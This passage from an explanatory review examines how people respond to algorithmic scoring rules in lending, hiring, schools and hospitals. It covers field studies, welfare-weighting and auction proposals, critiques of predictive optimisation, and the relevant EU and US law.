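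The second advantage can be considerable even if all the settings are equally good. If the results of 16 settings differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best will on average look about 0.035 better than a typical one. A search that includes zero for both weights also includes plain accuracy training, so it cannot do worse than that method on the data used for the search. A fairer test would give every method the same number of attempts, choose the weights on one part of the data and compare the results on another.

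On the synthetic data, the printed totals are also between 0.17 and 0.19 higher than the sum of their printed parts, which makes the totals unreliable. Because the excess is nearly the same for each method, it changes the differences between methods by at most 0.02 and cannot explain the large gain on this data.

The sum also gives equal weight to a point of accuracy, a point of average improvement and a point of under-rating, which a lender and its applicants may well disagree with. The separate results for each kind of welfare are more informative than the total because readers can apply their own weights to them.

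### Rules that a weighted sum misses

Xie and Zhang describe the rules their method finds as Pareto optimal, meaning that no other available rule does better on one objective without doing worse on another. This is true if training finds the lowest possible weighted total of the losses and every weight is positive, because a rule with a lower loss on one objective and no higher loss on the rest would have an even lower total.

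In practice, training may not reach the lowest total. The predicted responses make the total rise and fall irregularly as the weights change, so small steps can end at a rule that is better than similar rules but not the best overall. The guarantee also covers only the training losses, not the welfare measures that Xie and Zhang report. For example, a rule with the lowest possible cross-entropy for its level of improvement may not have the highest accuracy for that level.

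The reverse problem is that some Pareto-optimal rules never have the lowest weighted total, whatever the weights. Suppose a bank can choose among three rules:

| Rule | Accuracy | Improvement | Accuracy + λ × improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.74 + 0.04λ |
| C | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 + 0.10λ |

A, B and C are all Pareto optimal. B beats A on the weighted sum only if λ is above 1.5, and beats C only if λ is below about 0.67, so no value of λ selects B. As the bank raises λ past 1, its choice jumps from A to C and accuracy drops by ten percentage points. A bank that tries many values of λ could easily conclude that no option exists between A and C.

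If the bank instead sets a minimum accuracy and looks for the rule that improves people most while meeting it, it can find B. A minimum of 0.72 rules out C, and B improves people more than A does. A manager may also find it easier to set a minimum than to choose a value for λ, because the minimum is in units the bank already uses.

The bank could also apply A to a random half of its applicants and C to the other half. Average accuracy would be 0.75 and average improvement 0.05, both better than under B. But two applicants with identical features could get different decisions, and only half the applicants would have any incentive to improve.

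## What do real decision systems show?

Nearly all the studies so far modeled people's responses to a rule with a formula. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) used a field experiment in Nairobi to measure how real people respond.

### Paying people to change how they use their phones

Many Kenyans borrow small sums through apps that calculate a credit score from how they use their phones. Around the time of the experiment, 27 per cent of adults had such a loan. Some people try to work out what raises their score. One fraudster studied a lender for months using 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day.

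Björkegren and colleagues built an app that imitated these lenders and recruited 1,557 people to use it. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants in cash each week. In some weeks the payment did not depend on phone use. In others, the app offered a random amount for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. Because the offers were random, the researchers could measure how much a reward changed behaviour.

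They assumed a quadratic cost like the one in the earlier examples. Changing a behaviour by d actions a week costs ½cd², so a reward of β cents per action leads people to change it by β/c actions a week. The last column below follows from the estimated costs.

| Behaviour | Estimated c | Extra actions a week for a reward of 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
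| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls with people not in the phone's contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 |

The rewards for each behaviour varied up to eightfold, and people's responses grew roughly in proportion. This supports the quadratic model over the alternative in which people respond only to the direction of the slope. But people responded less to deductions than to rewards, which neither the quadratic model nor simple loss aversion predicts.

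People also differed in how easily they could change their behavior. Someone at the 90th percentile found it about twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Gaming harms accuracy because of these differences. If everyone sent ten extra texts, the lender could subtract ten from each person's count.

### A rule that anticipates gaming

In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to participants if it "guessed" that they had a high income, or some other trait such as high intelligence. The payment was a weighted sum of at most three behaviours. Some participants faced a standard rule, trained on how people used their phones when nothing depended on it. Others faced a robust rule, trained on how the model predicted they would respond. For income, the two rules paid or deducted these amounts, in cents:

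| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Each call made | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Each text sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Each text received | +0.065 | 0 |
| Each text sent or received in the evening | 0 | −0.121 |

The robust rule reduces wasted effort by putting much less weight on sending texts, which people can easily change. Based on the estimated costs, a typical participant would spend effort worth about 2.7 cents a week on gaming the standard rule and 0.6 cents on gaming the robust one. By contrast, in the model of Milli and colleagues, a bank that anticipates gaming raises its threshold and so makes qualified people work harder.

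The researchers measured accuracy by comparing each payment with the amount the person should have received given their true trait. The table shows the typical error across all the traits (the root mean squared error).

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weights secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Weights disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When participants knew the weights, the robust rule's error was 11 per cent lower than the standard rule's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was 19 cents and could easily be due to chance. Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23 per cent. If a lender using the standard rule in secret switched to the robust rule and disclosed it, its error would rise by only 9.3 per cent.

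Gaming did less damage than the model predicted. The model predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule, but the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction for the robust rule, $4.02, was close. The rules were also poor predictors to begin with. Phone use explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in income or in intelligence test results, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment.

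When participants in the experiment were told the rule's weights, 75 per cent of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 39 per cent when the weights were secret. Participants who were told only to act like high earners tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, though these changes were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In Xie and Zhang's terms, people who were told the weights had K = 1, while the others didn't know even the local slope.

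Sending fewer texts does not raise anyone's income, so the experiment could not measure improvement. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, states that the model leaves out behaviours that affect the outcome, such as studying for a test.

Few lenders could run such an experiment, so Björkegren and colleagues also asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations reported in a 2026 appendix to the paper, training on the guessed costs still reduced the predicted error of a disclosed income rule from $3.88 to $3.64, while training on the measured costs reduced it to $3.59. The guesses did not help the rule for intelligence.

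### Applicants who know that an AI will assess them

People who don't know a rule may still respond to what they imagine it rewards. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) tested this in 12 studies with 13,342 participants, telling some that an AI would assess them and others that a human would.

In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college and rated on scales from 1 to 7 how they would approach an unspecified task.

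| | AI assessor | Human assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Own approach is analytical | 6.00 | 5.59 |
| Own approach is intuitive | 4.20 | 4.82 |
| Assessor values analytical qualities over intuitive ones | 5.79 | 4.19 |

The last row suggests why people changed how they described themselves. They expected an AI to prefer analytical people, and those with a stronger expectation described themselves as more analytical.

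In a second study, people who expected an AI assessor described themselves as more analytical than people who faced no assessment, so expecting an AI took people further from how they ordinarily describe themselves. In another study, the effect was stronger among younger people but did not differ significantly with how much people knew about AI.

The evidence from real applicants is weaker. Goergen and colleagues advertised a real event-planning job on Upwork, a website for freelancers, and received 278 applications. On a scale from intuitive (1) to analytical (7), applicants rated themselves 4.41 on average if they expected an AI to assess them and 4.02 if they expected a human, but the two groups may not have been comparable. Goergen and colleagues also surveyed 1,421 job applicants who had played a recruitment company's assessment games. Applicants who suspected that an algorithm was assessing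 them reported adjusting their behaviour more, but the correlation was only 0.12.

None of these people knew what the assessor rewarded. If an employer's rule gives no weight to an analytical style, applicants gain nothing by adopting one, and the employer learns less about them. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act require some organisations to disclose that they use AI. The Kenyan and applicant studies suggest that disclosing the use of AI can have quite different effects from disclosing the rule. Participants in Kenya who saw the weights mostly changed their behaviour in the rewarded direction, whereas applicants who know only that an AI is involved have to guess what it rewards.

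These experiments record how people present themselves. They do not show whether the people an employer selects go on to do the job well.

### Hospitals with published death rates

When an institution responds to a score, other people may bear the consequences. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on how many patients died after heart bypass surgery at each hospital or under each surgeon. A hospital can improve its figures by operating better or by avoiding patients who are likely to die.

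An invented example shows how far the second method can mislead. Suppose 90 of a hospital's patients have a 2 per cent risk of dying in surgery and 10 very ill patients have a 12 per cent risk. On average, 3 of the 100 patients die. If the hospital stops operating on the very ill patients, its published death rate falls from 3 to 2 per cent. But if those ten patients have a 20 per cent risk of dying without surgery, average deaths among all 100 patients rise from 3 to 3.8. Adjusting the published rates for how ill patients are reduces the incentive to turn away very ill patients, but only for aspects of illness recorded in the data.

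Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002), in *Is More Information Better?*, studied the effects of the report cards using national data on older patients in Medicare, the American public insurance programme. They looked at everyone who might need heart surgery, so their results include patients whom hospitals turned away. They found that hospitals did select patients. According to a University of Bristol summary of the study, severely ill patients received fewer bypass operations and more of the less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover.

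The report cards also did some good. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, more of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases. But overall, spending rose and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards reduced welfare, at least in the short run.

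This is evidence of harm from a response to a score, but Xie and Zhang's safety measure would not capture it directly, because the people harmed were patients. The measure counts losses only among those the rule scores, here hospitals and surgeons.

### Accurate warnings about school dropout

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a system that used more than 40 features of each middle-school pupil to predict whether they would graduate on time. Twice a year, schools received a list that marked each pupil as low (green), moderate (yellow) or high (red) risk, as The Markup's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin's racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023) describes. The question here is whether accurate scores helped pupils, since they had nothing to gain from gaming them.

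In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined nearly a decade of records and found that the system accurately ranked pupils by their risk of dropping out. To estimate its effect on graduation, they compared pupils whose scores fell just on either side of a cut-off between risk categories. These pupils are nearly alike, but schools receive a more serious warning about those on the higher-risk side. The warnings may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the researchers could not rule out zero effect.

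One possible explanation is that schools did not know what to do with the warnings. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the department gave schools no guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what the schools did. Researchers therefore cannot tell whether schools ignored the warnings or tried things that did not work. Similar tools may have worked better in other schools. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence from 2017 that early warning systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure, though neither outcome is the same as graduation.

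Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools need individual scores. They argue that even if individual predictions were highly accurate and effective help existed, the state could direct that help just as efficiently using only pupils' schools and districts. Perdomo told The Markup that Wisconsin is so segregated that data on whole schools or districts predict dropout as reliably as individual scores do. The state could then fund the schools where many pupils drop out.

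The scores may also have harmed some pupils. The Markup found that the system raised false alarms about Black and Hispanic pupils more often than about white pupils, and one former pupil said that a high-risk label denies children a chance. But a false alarm does not prove that the system under-rated anyone. If it correctly gives ten pupils a 60 per cent chance of graduating and flags them all, about six of the warnings will be false. To measure agent welfare, researchers would have to compare the scores with the graduation rates of similar pupils.

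### Better predictions or more help

An agency choosing between improving its predictions and helping more people can compare the two directly. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, study this choice using the example of a job centre that wants to find the people who will be unemployed longest. The centre scores everyone and interviews as many of the worst-scoring people as it can. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues measure success as the share of the worst-off people it interviews.

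Suppose the centre wants to find the worst-off fifth of jobseekers and can interview a fifth of all jobseekers. Its scores explain 25 per cent of the variation in outcomes. If scores and outcomes follow bell curves, the paper's formula gives these results:

| | Share of people interviewed | Variation explained | Share of the worst-off found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 25% | 44% |
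| Better predictions | 20% | 45% | 54% |
| More interviews | 40% | 25% | 69% |

The centre would find about 2.4 times as many additional people through the extra interviews as through the better predictions, so it should choose the interviews unless they cost more than 2.4 times as much. Costs matter here because adding twenty percentage points of interviews is not naturally equivalent to adding twenty percentage points of explained variation.

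Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove a similar result for small changes. If the scores explain between 15 and 85 per cent of the variation, and the centre can interview no more people than it wants to find, an extra point of capacity is worth at least as much as an extra point of explained variation. They estimate that the scores in most current systems explain about 20 per cent. Better prediction matters most when the scores explain almost nothing, or when they are nearly perfect and the centre can interview exactly as many people as it wants to find.

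Real data do not follow neat bell curves, so the researchers repeated the analysis with records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers. They found the same pattern, and extra capacity had an even greater advantage when the changes were larger.

The measure counts finding someone who needs help as a success, whether or not the interview leads to a job. It also assumes that interviewing someone who doesn't need help does no harm. This assumption is reasonable for a job centre but not for a bank, which cannot double its lending without accepting more people who will default.

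### What the studies measured

None of these studies measured all four of Xie and Zhang's quantities on one deployed rule.

| Study | Decision-maker welfare | Agent improvement | Agent safety | Agent welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Björkegren and colleagues | Error of the payments | No, the traits were fixed | No | No |
| Goergen and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Dranove and colleagues | No | Health of patients, not of those scored | Only for sicker patients as a group | No |
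| Perdomo and colleagues | Accuracy of the risk ranking | Graduation, with an uncertain result | No | No |
| Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues | Share of the worst-off found, without deploying a rule | No | No | No |

Björkegren and colleagues knew both the payment and the true trait, so they could have calculated agent welfare, but their measure of error combines underpayments and overpayments.

Safety is the hardest of the four to observe. A pupil either graduates or doesn't, so nobody can see that a warning lowered one pupil's chance from 80 to 76 per cent. A rise in the overall graduation rate can also hide such losses. To detect them, researchers would have to decide in advance which groups might lose out and follow each separately.

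## Who should decide how much accuracy to give up?

A job centre can compare better predictions with more interviews by counting how many people each would help it find. A bank has no such common unit when it gives up accuracy to improve its applicants or rate them more fairly, so someone has to decide how much accuracy those gains are worth. Rosenfeld and Xu argue that even an institution that aims only for accuracy has made such a judgement.

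### Accuracy as a choice of weights

The argument comes from welfare economics, which studies how a society should share out limited resources. Economists in this field rate outcomes with a *social welfare function*. Rosenfeld and Xu use a common form of it:

welfare = E[w(x) × u(x, y)].

Here u is what a person with features x and outcome y gains from the decision, and w(x) is how much that gain counts. If u is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and w is 1 for everybody, welfare is the same as accuracy.

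One of their examples is a school that predicts which pupils would benefit from extra help. Suppose it has 100 pupils from richer families and 100 from poorer ones, and must choose between two rules. Rule A is right about 90 of the richer pupils and 60 of the poorer ones, while Rule B is right about 80 and 68, so A is more accurate, at 75 per cent against 74. But if a correct prediction about a poorer pupil counts w times as much as one about a richer pupil, A scores 90 + 60w and B scores 80 + 68w, so B is better when w is above 1.25. A school that picks A because it is more accurate has in effect decided that w is no higher than 1.25, probably without discussing it.

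Rosenfeld and Xu want a *social planner* to set the weights openly. The planner could be a company's management or an outside body such as a government. It might give more weight to people on low incomes, or make sure that everyone reaches some minimum. Researchers would supply training methods that produce a wide range of efficient rules, and the planner would choose one of those rules. Xie and Zhang's λ₁ and λ₂ are similar weights, but they apply to objectives rather than people.

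The argument shows convincingly that nobody can train a rule without weighting people somehow, but that does not make equal weights a bad choice. They are easy to check, and they stop a planner from favouring a group for political or commercial reasons. The argument also leaves open where the planner's authority comes from. A bank's managers answer to its shareholders, not to its applicants. A government has a better claim to speak for applicants, but it knows less about the bank's data.

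In the May 2026 version of their paper, Rosenfeld and Xu list further criticisms of welfare economics, including its subjectivity and its need to measure and compare what different people gain. They also mention alternatives, such as the economist Amartya Sen's *capabilities approach*, which asks whether people can achieve what they seek, and methods from social choice theory, which combine many people's preferences into one decision. They regard these as complements to their own proposal.

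Measuring what a correct prediction is worth to people may be the harder problem in practice. People who are asked have a reason to exaggerate if they know that a higher answer will make the rule more accurate for them.

### An auction for correct predictions

*Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions*, by Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld, offers a way to get honest answers. Each person in the training data bids an amount for a correct prediction. The system then trains its rule to minimise

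(1/m) Σ bᵢ × lossᵢ,

plus a term that discourages overly complicated rules. Here m is the number of people, bᵢ is person i's bid and lossᵢ measures how badly the rule fits that person. Anyone whose prediction is correct pays the smallest bid that would still have secured it, which is often zero. Anyone whose prediction is wrong pays nothing.

Suppose three patients have the same blood test reading, so a rule based on the reading must give them all the same diagnosis. Elif has the disease, while Hugo and Jonas do not. A correct diagnosis is worth 10 to Elif, 4 to Hugo and 3 to Jonas. The most accurate rule diagnoses all three as healthy, which is correct for Hugo and Jonas and worth 7 in total. If all three bid truthfully, the auction instead produces a rule that diagnoses them all as ill, which is correct only for Elif but worth 10. She pays 7, the sum of Hugo's and Jonas's bids, because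 any lower bid would have lost.

Elif cannot gain by lying. If she bids 20, she still pays 7, since her price depends only on the other bids. If she bids less than 7, she misses a diagnosis that would have left her 3 better off. If the diagnosis were worth only 6 to her and she bid 8, she would win but pay 7, leaving her 1 worse off.

The method requires that a higher bid never make the rule worse for the bidder. Sadi and colleagues prove this for most common ways of training a classifier. When Elif raises her bid, errors about her count more in training and nothing else changes, so training will switch to another rule only if that rule fits her better. A theorem published by the economist Roger Myerson in 1981 then guarantees that suitable prices make honest bidding the best strategy, whatever the others do.

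Few people have to pay. The auction takes place once, before the rule is used, and people the rule scores later pay nothing. A person in the training data pays only if the rule is right about them and would have been wrong had they bid nothing. Such people lie close to the boundary between the two predictions. With more data, more people lie near the boundary, but each has less influence on where it falls. For linear rules trained in standard ways, Sadi and colleagues prove that these effects cancel out, so the expected total payment stays below a fixed amount however many people take part. The result fails for nearest-neighbour methods, which predict the majority label among the most similar past cases. Each prediction depends on only a few neighbours, so each person's influence does not shrink with more data, and total payments grow with the number of people.

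The experiments used census data on who earns more than $50,000. The researchers assigned each person a value for a correct prediction instead of collecting real bids.

| How the researchers assigned values | Change in welfare | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| By usual weekly working hours | up to +5% | small loss |
| Higher for people who earn over $50,000 | up to +23% | up to −21% |

At most 20 people would have had to pay, even in the larger samples. Real bidders may be less predictable. Sadi and colleagues cite experiments in which people did not bid truthfully even though they knew it was their best strategy.

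### Bids from people with different incomes

In the second row of the table, the extra welfare came from giving high earners more correct predictions and everyone else fewer. The researchers chose those values to make the effect easy to see, but real bids could produce a similar pattern because people with more money can bid more.

Suppose the diagnosis matters as much to Elif as before, but she is poor and can bid only 5. Hugo and Jonas now outbid her, and the rule misses her disease. Sadi and colleagues acknowledge that some people could not afford to bid what a prediction is worth to them, and that in some settings it would be unethical to charge at all. They suggest that the system could subsidise the payments, or that people could give up something other than money, for example by accepting a deliberately less reliable service. A subsidy would relieve the few who pay, but if Elif knew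 in advance that someone else would cover her whole bill, she would have reason to bid as high as she could.

The proof suggests a better remedy, in which a planner multiplies poorer people's bids by a fixed factor. If the factor for Elif is 2, her bid of 5 counts as 10, she gets the correct diagnosis, and she pays 3.5. A higher bid still cannot make the rule worse for her, so bidding honestly is still her best strategy. Although an auction can reveal what people would pay, someone still has to choose the factor, which determines how much each person's money counts and plays the same role as Rosenfeld and Xu's w(x).

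Lending poses a more basic difficulty because an applicant who expects to default would prefer that the bank wrongly predict repayment, and an auction for accuracy does not account for that preference.

### A menu of profit and welfare

Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, offer a more modest way to help a policymaker, which is to work out the best available combinations of profit and welfare. For each person, the institution estimates the profit p from accepting them and the change w in welfare that acceptance would bring. It then accepts everyone for whom

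(1 − α)p + αw ≥ 0.

The weight α runs from 0, where only profit counts, to 1, where only welfare does. As α rises, the accepted group changes, and the resulting pairs of total profit and total welfare trace the *Pareto frontier*, the set of Pareto-optimal choices.

Suppose a lender considers four loans and measures both quantities in hundreds of dollars, where w is the change in the borrower's finances after a year.

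| Purpose of the loan | Profit p | Welfare w | Accepted when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car for work | 3 | 1 | always |
| Holiday | 1 | −4 | α is at most 0.2 |
| Training course | −1 | 3 | α is at least 0.25 |
| Medical bill | −3 | 2 | α is at least 0.6 |

The lender can then show the policymaker this menu:

| Loans made | Total profit | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Car, holiday | 4 | −3 |
| Car | 3 | 1 |
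| Car, training | 2 | 4 |
| Car, training, medical bill | −1 | 6 |

Giving up the first unit of profit raises welfare by 4 units, and giving up the second raises it by 3. In the last step, the lender gives up 3 units of profit for only 2 of welfare. Rolf and colleagues prove that returns diminish in this way in general, so a small departure from maximum profit usually gains the most welfare per unit of profit given up.

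They found the same pattern in data on 39,817 YouTube videos. Profit was a measure of engagement based on view counts, and welfare was a quality score based on how likely a video was to promote a debunked conspiracy theory. Compared with choosing the videos with the most engagement, giving up 0.1 per cent of engagement could raise average quality by 1.1 per cent. Near the other end of the frontier, raising quality by a further 0.3 per cent meant losing 5.2 per cent of engagement.

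The menu can mislead if the estimates of w are wrong. If the lender wrongly believed that the holiday loan would leave the borrower better off by 1, it would make that loan at every α. A policymaker who chose the car, holiday and training loans would expect welfare of 5 and get 0. Rolf and colleagues found the same problem when they used physical measurements of abalone, a shellfish, to choose which ones to harvest. Welfare was higher for older animals, because harvesting them does less harm to the stock. A model trained on 33 animals still gave a useful menu, but with only 16 the estimates were so poor that putting any weight on welfare reduced it.

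This method also treats p and w as fixed for each person. But if borrowers learned that the lender favours training courses, some who wanted money for a holiday would say it was for a course. A menu for the rules that Xie and Zhang study would have to account for how people respond, which makes its welfare column even harder to estimate.

A result from Rolf and colleagues supports Rosenfeld and Xu. A bank that maximises profit while accepting the same share of each of two groups behaves exactly as if it placed a positive welfare value on accepting members of one group and a negative value on accepting members of the other. Fairness rules therefore also imply welfare weights, even if nobody has written them down.

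A menu also lets two parties share the decision. A regulator could require the lender in the example to keep total welfare at zero or above. The lender would drop the holiday loan and lose 1 unit of profit, but could still choose among the other three rows. The regulator would not have to set α or understand the model. But it would have to check the lender's estimates of w, because a lender that overstates them can keep its most profitable loans.

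### Is the whole approach illegitimate?

All these proposals assume that an institution may score people by their predicted futures as long as it uses the right weights. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) reject that assumption in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They use the term *predictive optimisation* for systems that predict a person's future with machine learning and base a decision about that person on the prediction. They studied eight such systems in detail, including one that scores borrowers for the lender Upstart and another that rates job candidates, and found at least partial evidence of the same seven flaws in each.

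To show how the flaws combine, they imagine an American state that drops its minimum driving age and licenses teenagers by their predicted risk of an accident. Neighbourhood and wealth predict accidents, so poorer teenagers are less likely to get a licence, and some families move house to improve their children's scores. The model works less well than expected because the state trained it only on drivers over 16 and, since accidents are rare, partly on speeding violations. Teenagers who pass think of themselves as safe drivers and take more risks. Those who fail can appeal, but nobody can tell them what to contest.

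A designer could reduce one of these problems, the house moves, by training the rule to account for how people will respond. Other flaws remain whatever weights the designer chooses. Wang and colleagues give the example of ImpactPro, a tool that picks patients for extra care by predicting what their treatment will cost. Some people get less treatment than they need, so their costs understate how ill they are. Raising the weight on improvement or on under-rating would not help if the tool also measured those by cost. In lending, repayment is a better target for the bank, but it does not measure whether the loan helped the borrower.

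Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to show that a system avoids the flaws before anyone uses it.

The natural reply is to ask what would replace the predictions. Wang and colleagues themselves set out the case against the alternatives, which is that human judgement is inconsistent, expensive and often biased, while officials' hand-written rules tend to be crude and are rarely tested. But they also point out that formulas simple enough to work out by hand often predict about as well as machine learning, and that agencies could test their rules. The point about formulas weakens the case for complex models more than the case for prediction itself, since such a formula still scores people by their likely future.

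Others would judge each system separately. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes questions for developers to work through about whether a predictive task is legitimate and whether the data suit it. *What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) argues that a tool is legitimate only if its defenders convince the people they advise and actively look for as many different counterarguments as they can.

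These replies partly agree with the objection, since Wang and colleagues also allow a developer to justify a particular system. The two sides still disagree about who has to produce the evidence. When a rule changes the people it scores, there is a good reason to put that burden on the institution, because only the institution holds the records and can run the trials. A bank could probably show that its scores predict repayment, but showing that nobody became less qualified by responding to them would be much harder, since none of the field studies has measured that.

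### What the law requires

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness, select job candidates or decide school admissions as *high-risk*. Three of the Act's duties relate to the objectives in Xie and Zhang's framework.

| Duty | Who must comply | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (Article 15) | The provider of the system | An "appropriate" level of accuracy, stated in the instructions for use |
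| Impact assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies, lenders and some others that use the system | Before first use, an assessment of who is likely to be affected and how they could be harmed |
| Explanation (Article 86) | The institution that makes the decision | On request, the system's role and the main elements of a decision that seriously affects someone |

The first two duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation, in Article 86, is in a different chapter. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), it follows the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, which the Omnibus left unchanged. But the provisions that classify a system as high-risk apply only from December 2027, so it is doubtful whether a rejected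 applicant can rely on the right before then.

Under the amended Act, a high-risk system already in use before the new date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that deploys its scoring model in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore avoid these duties indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

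None of the three duties requires a bank to measure improvement, or safety in Xie and Zhang's sense. The Act uses "safety" to mean people's health and physical safety. It also doesn't require the highest possible accuracy, so a bank may give some up to help its applicants, but nothing obliges it to. The impact assessment comes closest to requiring such measurement, because an applicant who takes on debt to raise a score has arguably suffered a harm that the bank could have foreseen. Much may depend on the questionnaire that the Omnibus requires the EU's AI Office to draw up for these assessments. If it includes a question about how people are likely to respond to the system, banks will have to consider such harms.

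By contrast, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally forbids lenders to treat applicants differently because of their race or sex. A lender therefore cannot simply adopt a social planner's weights, and the lower threshold for Black applicants that Valdrighi and colleagues simulated would be legally risky at best. The Act also entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to name the main factors that counted against the applicant, not just say that the score was too low.

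This law does not require lenders to measure improvement or safety either, although the reasons they give influence both. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A rejection letter can therefore cite "number of open credit lines" and leave the applicant to guess whether to open another or close one.
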